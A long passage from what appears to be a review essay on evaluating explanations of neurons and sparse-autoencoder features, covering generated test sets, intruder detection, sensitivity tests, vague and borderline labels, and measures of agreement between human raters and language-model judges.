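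Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed a test of this kind for neurons in image classifiers. They give the explanation to an image generator as its prompt and collect, for example, 50 pictures. They then compare the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, using two scores. The first, AUC, takes every pair of one generated picture and one control photograph, and is the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. A neuron that can't tell the two groups apart scores about 0.5. The second is the mean activation difference:

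(mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs.

The method was tested on 50 output-layer neurons from each of four classifiers. Each of these neurons stands for a known class, such as "coffee mug". The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49.

### The writer's idea of a typical example

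Kopf and colleagues describe the generated pictures as "prototypical" for the explanation. Such pictures are reasonable for testing whether a neuron responds to clear cases. But an image generator asked for "pet" will probably draw dogs and cats, so nobody has to decide whether a monkey can be a pet. The output neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, as one would expect if the generated pictures were more typical of the class than the photographs.

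These tests are also poor at detecting that an explanation is too narrow. Suppose the pets unit has an activation of 10 for every dog and cat and 0 for everything else, and the control set has 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show a pet. If the explanation is "dog", the generator draws dogs, which activate the unit more strongly than 980 of the 1,000 controls do, so AUC is 0.98. If the explanation is "pet", the generator draws dogs and cats, and AUC is again 0.98. With a full set of labels, F1 would have been lower for "dog" than for "pet".

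Oikarinen and colleagues describe generated test sets as inherently missing labels, because the only inputs labelled as containing the concept are the ones that the generator made. They tested the effect of missing labels by randomly deleting half of a concept's correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. Ordinary correlation fell in 99 per cent of cases, but the form of AUC that Kopf and colleagues use fell in only 53 per cent, and the mean activation difference in 60 per cent.

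Some explanations are also hard for an image generator to draw. MILAN, one of the explanation methods that Kopf and colleagues compared, had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 on six classifiers. It tends to produce explanations such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". Kopf and colleagues say the generator's trouble with such prompts probably contributed a lot to the low scores, but add that an explanation ought to be understandable in the first place. A low score may be due to the explanation or the generator, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

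The test is still in use. *LINE* (2026), a method for explaining neurons in vision models, uses it as a benchmark. The method also generates pictures of candidate concepts while searching for an explanation. If the image generators used in the search and the benchmark have similar stereotypes, an explanation that fits those stereotypes has an advantage in both.

### Moving the test to text

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the same two scores to language models, using text samples written by a model instead of pictures. The method gives each unit five descriptions, because many units respond to several things. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five had a mean AUC of 0.85. When the researchers gave the neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still had 0.65, because picking the best of five lifts the score above 0.5 even when the descriptions are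 useless. The average over all five is a fairer comparison with methods that write only one description. It was 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 for the explanations from Bills and colleagues.

The writer's output depends heavily on its instructions. *SAEExplainer* asks for sentences that "unambiguously match the feature description", which rules out borderline cases. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) asks for a sentence with all the key terms of the description, and for a neutral sentence on "a completely unrelated topic". A unit that responds only to the key terms would do very well on this test. Wu and colleagues tell their writer to try to avoid copying words from the concept's definition, which makes it harder for such a unit to do well. The same explanation could therefore get a good score with one prompt and a bad score with the other, even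 though both sets of sentences fit it.

### Hard negatives in AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues built their test from 500 concepts, all Neuronpedia descriptions of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o mini answers ordinary instructions, such as a question about private schools, while working the concept into the answer. The texts without the concept are answers that the Gemma model under study gave to other instructions.

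An unrelated answer is an easy negative, so they add harder ones in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini lists up to ten common words closely related to the concept.
2. It looks for another meaning of each word that has nothing to do with the concept.
3. It compares the two meanings and rejects the new one if they overlap at all.
4. It writes an answer that uses the word in its other meaning and avoids the concept.

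A test for the concept of death might include some texts where "die" means to stop living and others where it means a gaming die. A unit that has only learned the word would fire on both, and the test would show this. Such texts make a better test than random text, and finding them by searching a corpus would be very slow.

But it only catches confusions between words. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the word "bridge" could lead to a text about the card game, but not to one about the Bay Bridge, because step 3 demands "no overlap whatsoever". The Bay Bridge is the more useful test, since the feature Templeton and colleagues found fires weakly on similar bridges. The instructions for step 1 also tell the model to return nothing if a concept is too broad or vague, so those concepts have no hard negatives, even though their boundaries are the ones people most need to know.

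The results suggest that generated text is too easy in another way. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words. Its mean AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.695 for the SAE features and 0.942 for the best method, which uses the model's activations. They say that word counting exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Some of its success is legitimate, because texts about baseball contain baseball words. But the classifier learned from 144 examples produced in the same way as the test, so it could also learn which words GPT-4o mini tends to use when it has to mention baseball. It may also have learned to tell GPT-4o mini's prose from Gemma's, since the two models wrote different halves of the data.

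When Wu and colleagues ignored Neuronpedia's descriptions and chose, for each concept, the feature that best separated the training texts, the mean AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs usually did have a feature that could recognise GPT-4o mini's version of the concept, but it often wasn't the one with that description. The 0.695 is therefore not a measure of SAE features in general, and Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result is partly due to the descriptions.

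Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found something similar when they used SAE features to steer a model's writing. They chose and described the features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given Stack Exchange posts. These features steered the model almost as well as a light form of retraining, but not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement comes from selection, because they kept only the best matches and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well.

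### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

All of these scores depend on both the unit and its explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) want to grade the unit alone. They also doubt that the meaning of every interpretable feature fits into a short phrase. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from the rest.

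In intruder detection, a rater sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only some other feature. The rater has to pick out the intruder. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Markers show the tokens on which the feature fired. The intruder has about as many markers as the other passages, placed on random tokens.

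Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the activations were strongest. Guessing would give 20 per cent. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

They then gave the task to several language models, and compared the results feature by feature.

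| Score for each feature | Correlation with people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The larger models agree well with people about which features are interpretable. The true agreement is probably higher than measured, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, and with 15 questions a feature's accuracy can easily be off by 12 percentage points by chance. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five questions each, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87. People also tended to find features more interpretable than the models did. Paulo and Belrose were pleased by this, since it suggests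 that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

Detection and fuzzing, which need an explanation, agree less with people's accuracy. This may be because some features are easy to recognise but hard to describe, or because the explainer described them badly. Fuzzing may do better than detection partly because it marks tokens, as intruder detection does.

The markers could also reveal the intruder. If a feature fires on whole phrases, four passages will have a marked phrase and the fifth will have marks scattered over words like "the" and "of". A rater could pick the odd one out without understanding the phrases. Paulo and Belrose don't report how well a rater could do from the marks alone, the comparison that Chen recommends for fuzzing.

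One of their experiments avoids this problem because all five passages activate the feature, so all the marks are real. The intruder differs only in the strength of its activation. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51 per cent of the time. When it had to find a strong activation among weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the best example of whatever the weak ones had in common. In any case, strong and weak activations of the same feature often differ in content, as the critics of the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" had argued.

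The last row of the table comes from a test that takes less compute and uses no language-model judge. A small network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the test checks whether the lists for activating passages are closer to one another than to those for other passages. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this network gives too much weight to a passage's general content and too little to the marked tokens, so its measure of similarity often differs from people's judgment.

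### Imitating what a feature fires on

In intruder detection, the rater never sees a text that fits the pattern but doesn't activate the feature. Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test to find such texts. They collect 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them, without telling it what the feature is supposed to mean. They instruct it to keep whatever the passages have in common and vary only what already varies. If all the passages contain the word "resource", some in computer code and some in ordinary questions, the new ones should do the same. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

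They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. Among these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on the automated interpretability test from *SAEBench*. But 82 of the 1,347, about 6 per cent, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they missed at least half of the imitations, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The usual test is unlikely to detect these failures, because nearly all its examples of the concept are passages on which the feature fired.

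Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. This would make sense if larger SAEs have more specialised features that take over particular cases, as happened with "short" and the "starts with S" feature.

A feature may stay silent because the imitation is bad. Tian and colleagues ran a blinded comparison in which raters judged 79 per cent of the failed imitations "indistinguishable", against 83 per cent of real activating passages, and called only one failed imitation "unrelated". This is good evidence that most of the failures were fair tests, but the comparison included only 24 real passages, so the imitations could be noticeably worse than the two percentages suggest.

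Some failures may be due to a lack of context. In about 30 per cent of the imitations, the words that should activate the feature come after five or fewer tokens, and features fail more often in these cases. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite a high interpretability score, and Tian and colleagues say that a lack of context could explain three of them.

### Similar in what respect?

Both tests still need someone to decide what the passages have in common, even though no one has to judge whether a text contains a named concept. For example, if GPT-4.1-mini sees 15 words that start with S and writes "short" as another example, but the feature doesn't fire on it, the feature's sensitivity drops. But the 15 words fit "starts with S, except for 'short'" just as well as "starts with S", and the longer description describes the feature better.

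Tian and colleagues say that their method works "as if we had a perfect explanation". I don't think this is quite right, because a perfect explanation of what the feature fires on would include the exception, and then not firing on "short" wouldn't be a failure. The test measures how far the feature departs from the concept that GPT-4.1-mini infers from the examples. That is still worth knowing, because people who look through a feature's examples will probably infer much the same concept and be misled in the same places.

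The raters make a similar decision when they compare a new text with a feature's examples and rate it "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". If the examples all mention the year 2000 and the new text mentions 2001, a rater who thinks the topic is years will choose "indistinguishable", and one who thinks it is the millennium may choose "closely related". They disagree about which texts belong to a concept that nobody has named.

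In intruder detection, how precisely a rater has to identify the concept depends mostly on the intruder. If four passages mention 2000 and the fifth is a pizza recipe, a rater will get the answer right whether they think the feature is about 2000, years or numbers. If the fifth mentions 2001, they have to realize that the feature is about 2000 specifically. The intruders come from passages that activate other features, and few of those passages will be near misses, so the test rarely includes borderline cases. Two raters can also agree on every answer while one has legal language in mind and the other semicolons.

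For the same reason, a high score doesn't show whether a particular explanation is true. A feature mistakenly described as "pizza" could still have perfect intruder accuracy and perfect sensitivity. Someone searching a list of a million features for signs of deception has to rely on the descriptions, so they would need to test those separately.

The sensitivity test, which uses imitations of a feature's own examples, can still help to interpret a test that uses texts written from a description. Suppose a model writes ten sentences from the description "days of the week" and the feature fires on only three. Either the description is wrong or the feature is unreliable. If the feature fires on nine of ten imitations of its own examples, the description is more likely to be at fault. Tian and colleagues saw a hint of this in their early experiments. When they added automated descriptions to the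 examples in the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

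## Whether vague and context-dependent concepts have a right label

Even when a test doesn't name the concept, someone has to decide whether a text about 2001 belongs with texts about 2000. Two careful raters can disagree without either making a mistake, because the wording of an explanation often leaves the answer open. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness, ambiguity and context dependence of ordinary language. They add that the same properties make language expressive, because people can adjust what words mean as they talk. Someone labelling texts for a neuron can't do this, because they have only the wording of the explanation.

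### Four ways to leave a label open

One explanation from Bills and colleagues, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", is ambiguous. It may cover words that start with those two letters, or English negative prefixes, including "un", "in" and "non". "Angle" clearly fits only the first reading and "unhappy" only the second, so the right label for each word depends on the reading.

Other explanations are underspecified. They have one meaning, but it is incomplete. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. Suppose the neuron fires only on periods, and the test has ten periods and ten question marks. F1 is 1 if the explanation covers only periods and 0.67 if it covers both. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is even harder to test because "mostly" is a claim about proportions, which a single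 text about 1995 can't disprove.

The example that Huang and colleagues made up, "years between 2000 and 2003", depends on context, because whether "between" includes the two ends varies with the subject. A shop that opens between Monday and Friday is open on Friday, but a village between Leeds and York is in neither city. People rarely notice this ambiguity in conversation, but an explanation of a neuron has no surrounding conversation to resolve it.

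The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" is also underspecified, but changing it to "pizza ingredients" would still leave it vague. Mozzarella clearly counts and engine oil clearly doesn't, but pineapple, flour and salt are open to argument. A vague concept has clear cases and clear non-cases, with no obvious line between them. Labellers constantly face this problem because "related to" is so common in the explanations from Bills and colleagues.

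Rewriting an explanation can remove ambiguity, underspecification and context dependence. For the punctuation neuron, a researcher can test whether it responds to question marks and change the explanation to "periods only" or "all sentence-ending punctuation". The new wording then needs a test on new texts, since the researcher chose it to fit the old ones. Vagueness is harder to remove. A longer definition of "ingredient" changes which cases are doubtful but seldom gets rid of them all.

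Huang and colleagues say that people would normally settle such questions by discussing what they meant, which the explanation methods of 2023 didn't allow. They also consider a more precise form of English, but readers would need training to understand it.

### Whether borderline cases have an answer

Suppose the explanation is "pets" and a text is about a family's hens, kept in the garden. Philosophers have three main accounts of whether the hens are pets.

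According to epistemicism, "pet" has a sharp boundary and the hens are on one side of it, although nobody can find out which. Every text then has a right label, so two raters who disagree about the hens can't both be correct. Many people doubt that loose everyday use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. Even if it does, researchers can't put a label into a concept vector if nobody can know it.

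According to supervaluationism, a vague word can be made precise in many ways that fit how people use it. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The hens are pets" would be neither, so the text has no right label. But if the unit's F1 is above 0.75 however "pet" is made precise in these ways, it is still true that F1 is above 0.75, even though no exact figure is correct.

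Under degree theories, the hens can be pets to some extent, say 0.4. Such a number can go into a concept vector. The usual objection is that nothing about the word "pet" makes 0.4 right and 0.41 wrong. This hardly matters for metrics that use only the order of the texts, but it matters more for ordinary correlation, which uses the numbers themselves.

### People who change their minds

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave two groups of students lists of words under category names such as "fruit" and "fish". One group rated how typical each word was of its category. The other group said whether each word belonged, and answered again about a month later. The students disagreed with one another on many words, and also changed their own answers on many. These words tended to have middling typicality ratings.

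The students agreed with their own earlier answers considerably more than with other people's. If they all had the same answer in mind and disagreed only through carelessness, a student would contradict herself about as often as she contradicted other students. So at least some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences in how people use the words. The formula that Oikarinen and colleagues use to combine crowd ratings does not allow for such differences.

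In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data and found that typicality largely predicts how likely people are to judge that an item belongs to a category. He traced some of the systematic exceptions to unfamiliar words and to associations unrelated to membership. Judgements of typicality and membership can differ because a penguin, for example, is certainly a bird but not a typical one. The same problem can arise when a judge rates how clearly a text expresses a concept, as in the test by Puri and colleagues. A text that mentions pizza in passing may get a middle rating, although nobody doubts that it mentions pizza.

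People also disagree about whole sentences, such as whether one follows from another. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that much of this disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that machine-learning researchers too often treat such variation as noise. She attributes it to genuine disagreement, subjectivity and questions with several plausible answers, and lists datasets that keep each rater's answer instead of merging the answers into one.

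None of this shows which philosophical account is right. A person who wavers over the hens may be missing a real boundary, or there may be no boundary. The results are evidence against assuming that enough careful raters would always agree. They don't show how common the problem is in neuron explanations, some of which are about things as definite as days of the week.

### One description for 101 features

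Even a description in fairly precise words can leave open how texts should be labelled. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed short descriptions that the *Sparse Feature Circuits* team had written by hand for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features have only 235 distinct descriptions. One description, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features, and 82 per cent of the features share their description with at least one other.

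To measure how well a description picks out its feature, McCann uses

log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n,

where N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given description, and the sum runs over all the descriptions. With 722 features, it takes 9.50 bits of information to identify one. The sum comes to 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows the description is still about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for roughly a third of that uncertainty.

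The figures may be slightly off. McCann reports 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, with one duplicate, which would leave 746 rather than 722. The collection exaggerates the problem, because it has many features from the same area of grammar. It also covers several layers of each model, and a network may well represent plural nouns in more than one.

Still, the annotators' notes show that the short descriptions left things out. Different features with the description "plural nouns" have notes such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". If the algebra feature doesn't activate on "The trees were bare", which contains a plural noun, it is wrong according to its description but correct according to its note. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have hedges such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except".

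Huang and colleagues similarly warn that "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers.

McCann proposes a test that would reward the missing detail. For a feature f, it finds neighbours, which are other features that fire on many of the same texts. For each neighbour, it pairs a text on which f fires but the neighbour doesn't with a text on which the neighbour fires but f doesn't. A judge uses f's explanation to rate how likely f is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that f fires on gets the higher rating. If f and its neighbour both respond to plural nouns, the explanation "plural nouns" should score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score higher.

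McCann did not run this test. The same paper also proposes an easier method, which is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share its exact wording. Rewording the explanation, for example as "nouns in the plural", would easily avoid this penalty without adding any information.

Adding detail can also make an explanation vaguer. "Scientific contexts" gives a reader more information about where the feature fires, but it is much vaguer than "plural nouns". People can usually agree whether "trees" is plural, but they will find it harder to agree whether a newspaper article about vitamins is scientific.

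### Whether most neurons have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers have greatly underestimated how understandable neurons are. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In the 2023 OpenAI project, which he started, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

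The estimate depends on someone deciding which contexts belong to the same job. Cammarata acknowledges that the share varies with the cutoff for weak activations and with "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, the same idiom in two languages could be one job or two. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, which he counts as related.

A tool made at least some of these decisions, and Cammarata's team then overruled it. The tool had assigned the *Titanic* neuron some "unrelated jobs" because it used only the preceding text. The team found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says that unrelated jobs almost always turn out this way on inspection. That may be true, but rechecking only the contexts that the tool labels unrelated can lower the number of unrelated jobs but not raise it. A balanced check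 would also reread the contexts it labels related.

It is easy to find a link between two contexts after the fact, because a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two texts. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later came to respond to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. His case is stronger than an explanation made up afterwards, because he followed neurons during training and watched such offshoots appear. This supports the claim that the neuron's inputs have a common history, but it doesn't settle whether they are one concept. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on that question and cares more about why the inputs share a neuron.

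A proposed link can also be tested. The best-known neuron that seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats and cars, is in an image model called Inception v1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now says that it was responding to a V shape that both have in common. If so, it should also respond to V shapes on other objects. A researcher who claims that a neuron responds to only one thing should write down what that thing is and test it like any other explanation. "Things related to the *Titanic*" will cover the weak activations on steam engines, but it also predicts activations on many other texts, and precision will fall if the neuron doesn't activate on them.

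Goodfire's follow-up paper relies less on what readers think is related. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. They therefore trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and how later neurons use its output, and group its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons in the model they studied have either one mode or one whose effects far outweigh the rest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) describes the result as one grouping of contexts and reasons for most neurons.

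This bases the decision on the network's connections instead of the meaning of texts, so researchers can apply the same procedure to every neuron. But they still need a rule for how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and they need names for the modes that people understand. One neuron in the paper has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "tornado". A reader could call these unrelated or point out that both words end in "-ado".

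The answer may also depend on whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at what it does. Shone and Dunlap found few cases of a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone labelling the input texts would see two unrelated topics where someone labelling the output would see one word.

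A high interpretability score doesn't settle whether a concept has a right label. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet scores 0.93 on an automated interpretability test. It is one of three neurons the paper uses as illustrations, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts, who worked on the 2023 audit, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models to see how many neurons they need for each token, and announced a labelling study as the next step, which may check the 90 per cent claim more directly. To be informative, that study would have to define "related" before anyone sees the neurons, and have people from outside both camps apply the definition.

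### Four policies for borderline texts

Researchers can drop borderline texts, force a yes or no, use graded labels, or report a range of scores. An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A unit has the explanation "pets" and is tested on 20 texts. Ten are clearly about pets (family dogs and cats), and four are about bridges. The other six are borderline. From most to least pet-like, they are about a child's pony, a stray cat that a family feeds, a police dog that goes home with its handler, garden hens, an ant farm and a beehive. The unit fires on all ten clear texts and three of the borderline ones.

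| Treatment of the six borderline texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Count none as pets (narrow reading) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Count all as pets (broad reading) | 0.81 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Give each a label of 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Dropping the six borderline texts, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit, gives the unit a perfect score, but it would get the same score if it fired on all six or on none. This is fine for a claim about clear cases only, provided the paper reports that it left out 30 per cent of the texts. However, the line between clear and borderline is itself vague, and someone who can see the activations may be tempted to call a text borderline when the unit gets it wrong. Graders should therefore sort the texts before they see the activations.

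Forcing a choice keeps every text in the test, and it would make sense if epistemicism were true and labellers were good at guessing where the line is. The narrow and broad readings give nearly the same F1 here, but for opposite reasons. On the narrow reading the unit fires on too much, and on the broad reading it misses things. A labeller may also follow neither reading consistently. If the labeller accepts k of the borderline texts, and the unit fires on j of those, then

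F1 = 2(10 + j) / (23 + k).

This is 1.00 if the labeller accepts exactly the three texts on which the unit fires, and 0.77 if the labeller accepts exactly the other three.

Graded labels can make a unit's score depend on which borderline texts it fires on. Suppose the three most pet-like borderline texts (the pony, the stray cat and the police dog) get a label of 0.75, and the other three (the hens, the ants and the bees) get 0.25. A unit that fires on the first three then has an F1 of 0.94, and one that fires on the other three has 0.83. Researchers often use the share of raters who say yes as the grade, but this can hide an ambiguity. If half the raters take "related to the prefix 'an'" to mean negation, "unhappy" gets 0.5, although it is a clear yes on that reading and a clear no on the other. Researchers should therefore settle ambiguities before they collect grades.

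Reporting the range of scores across readings, the policy closest to supervaluationism, shows how much the score depends on the choice of reading. The narrow and broad readings alone give 0.87 to 0.90. Allowing every possible labeling of the six texts gives 0.77 to 1.00, but this includes implausible readings, because nobody who counts a beehive as a pet would refuse to count a pony. If each reading is instead a single cutoff in the list, ordered from most to least pet-like, the range is 0.87 to 1.00 for a unit that fires on the three most pet-like texts and 0.77 to 0.90 for one that fires on the three least pet-like.

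If several raters have each labelled every text, researchers can report a range of scores without collecting more labels. They can calculate F1 separately with each person's labels and give the lowest and highest scores alongside the average. Each score reflects one reader's actual answers, though some of the spread will come from labelling mistakes. If the scores are far apart because people understood the explanation differently, rewriting the explanation will probably help more than collecting further labels.

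## What agreement between raters shows

Few research teams can afford to have several people label every text. More often, people label a small sample, the team measures how well these labelers agree with one another and with a language-model judge, and the judge labels everything else. The team then trusts the judge because of the measured agreement, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with how the judge handles difficult texts.

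### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It is always high when one label is rare. If two raters each pick one text out of 100 at random and label only that one yes, they will agree on at least 98 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had answered at random while keeping their actual proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they answer at random.

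*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports both measures. It explains the sub-networks of gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. Each explanation describes the tokens sent to one sub-network, and often lists several unrelated patterns, such as words for injuries and names of electronic components. Two people and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled whether the marked tokens fit the explanation in each of 150 passages, six for each of 25 sub-networks.

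| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.807 | 0.487 | 0.62 |
| A person and the judge | 0.857 | 0.602 | 0.64 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for pₑ, which for the two people gives (0.807 − 0.487) / (1 − 0.487) = 0.62. Two raters reach that level by chance if each gives the same answer about three-quarters of the time, since 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. These invented counts fit the reported figures closely:

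| | Second person: common label | Second person: rarer label |
|---|---|---|
| First person: common label | 98 | 15 |
| First person: rarer label | 14 | 23 |

The two people agree on 121 of the 150 passages. But at least one of them gave the rarer label to 52 passages, and both gave it to only 23. If the rarer label is "yes", they agree on fewer than half of the passages that either thinks fit the explanation.

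Lasy and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as consistent as a human rater. But the judge's kappa is 0.115 higher, and the two kappas have standard deviations of 0.165 and 0.150 when the sample is redrawn. The difference is not statistically significant, and the judge could easily be somewhat worse than a second human rater.

Part of the judge's 0.857 is also guaranteed, because when two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, the judge has to agree with one of them. If 0.857 is the average of its agreement with each person, the judge matched 257 of 300 human labels. The people disagreed on 29 passages, which gave 29 matches whatever the judge answered. The other 228 matches came from 114 passages where the judge agreed with both people, and it contradicted both on the remaining seven. So when the two people agreed, the judge gave their answer 94 per cent of the time, which is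 good.

Contested passages matter because the judge handles them by a set policy. It rates each passage from 0 to 4, and a 2 means that the match is "plausible but ambiguous or incomplete". Lasy and colleagues count a 2 as a yes, whereas Puri and colleagues discard their middle rating. Counting a 2 as a no could change an explanation's score considerably without changing the judge's agreement with people on the contested passages.

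### Labels that match and scores that don't

A judge can agree with people on almost every text and still rank features differently. In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators wrote their own explanations for 30 SAE features, then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. Their predictions matched those of the judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 per cent of the time. Each feature's score is the share of correct predictions. The scores from an annotator's predictions correlated with those from the judge's at only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

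Each annotator made 450 predictions, so a match of 97.3 per cent leaves about 12 that differed. That is enough to change how the features rank if their scores are all similar. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes on 12 of the 30 features, one mistake on nine and two on the other nine. If an annotator makes one more or one fewer mistake than the judge on 12 features, the correlation can drop to about 0.75. The average over all 30 features would hardly change, so this judge may be good enough for comparing two kinds of SAE but not for picking out the worst features in one.

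Kappa corrects for a rare label but not for easy texts, so it wouldn't have revealed this problem. If the annotators and the judge each said yes to a third of the texts, chance agreement would be 0.56 and kappa 0.94. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, the feature fires on words for round shapes. Five of the 15 texts describe something round or circular, nine have nothing to do with shape, and only one, about the "eleventh round" of a competition, needs any thought.

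Correlation has a different weakness. It ignores any constant difference between raters, so if a judge scored every feature 0.2 lower than people did, the correlation would still be 1. It also doesn't show whether raters agree on individual texts. In intruder detection, Claude and people found mostly the same features easy, but they may have made their mistakes on different passages.

### A test for replacing annotators

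None of these measures has an accepted threshold for replacing human annotators with an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argue that a judge only has to be about as good as the person a team would otherwise hire. The test needs at least three human annotators, and 50 to 100 texts are often enough.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, compare the judge's label and that annotator's label with the labels from the remaining annotators.
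2. Let ρ_judge be the share of texts on which the judge agrees with the others at least as well as the left-out annotator does, and let ρ_person be the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. If so, the judge beats that annotator.
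4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε, the allowance given to the judge, at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This is generous. For example, the judge and the left-out annotator might tie on 83 of 100 texts, with the judge doing better on 5 and the annotator on 12. The annotator is then ahead by 0.07, but with ε at 0.15 the judge still wins, with a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction. Passing therefore means that the judge isn't much worse than a person.

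Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this test to justify using GPT-4o mini as the judge in their steering evaluation. For 100 features, the judge and three graduate students each read a description and three sets of texts, then chose the set that a model had written with the feature turned up. With ε at 0.15, the judge beat all three students, giving it a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03). This is better evidence than agreement usually provides, because each question has a known answer and the paper reports that the judge outperformed the students. But it supports using the judge only for this task, not for deciding whether a single sentence contains a concept.

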